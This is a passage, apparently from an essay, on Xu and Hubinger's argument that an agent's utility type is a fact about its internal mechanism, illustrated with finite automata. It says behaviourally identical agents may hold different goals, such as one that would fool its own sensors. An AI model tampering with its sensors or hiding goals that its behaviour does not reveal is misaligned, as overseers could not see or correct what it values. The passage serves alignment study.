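Xu and Hubinger respond to the limits of behavioural evidence by treating an agent's utility type as a fact about its mechanism. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, they compare differences in utility type to the difference between two kinds of simple computing machine, deterministic and nondeterministic finite automata. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same output for every input, but the equivalent may need exponentially more states. For a nondeterministic automaton with 20 states, it could need about a million. An observer couldn't tell the two machines apart from their inputs and outputs, but could do so by inspecting their internal structure.

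Agents can differ in the same way. One agent might try to follow a rule because it values being the kind of system that follows it, while another might get utility from each action the rule recommends. Xu and Hubinger show that the two can behave identically although they make decisions differently. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know it can fool its own sensors will act the same way whether it cares about its observations or about the world.

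If an agent's program is readable, inspecting it can settle whether the agent has ties. The code of the robot in the corridor would show two equal numbers and a rule for taking the first, which watching a hundred trips could not reveal. Xu and Hubinger expect many training procedures to produce agents that search explicitly for ways to achieve a goal, so trained systems may contain something comparable. They also suggest rewarding agents during training for what they value as well as for what they do, but say that this would require better tools for understanding how such systems work.

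None of a neural network's internal quantities is labeled as its utility, so the observer also has to choose which one to examine. That choice can determine the answer, as it did for the perceptron's weighted sums and yes-or-no outputs.
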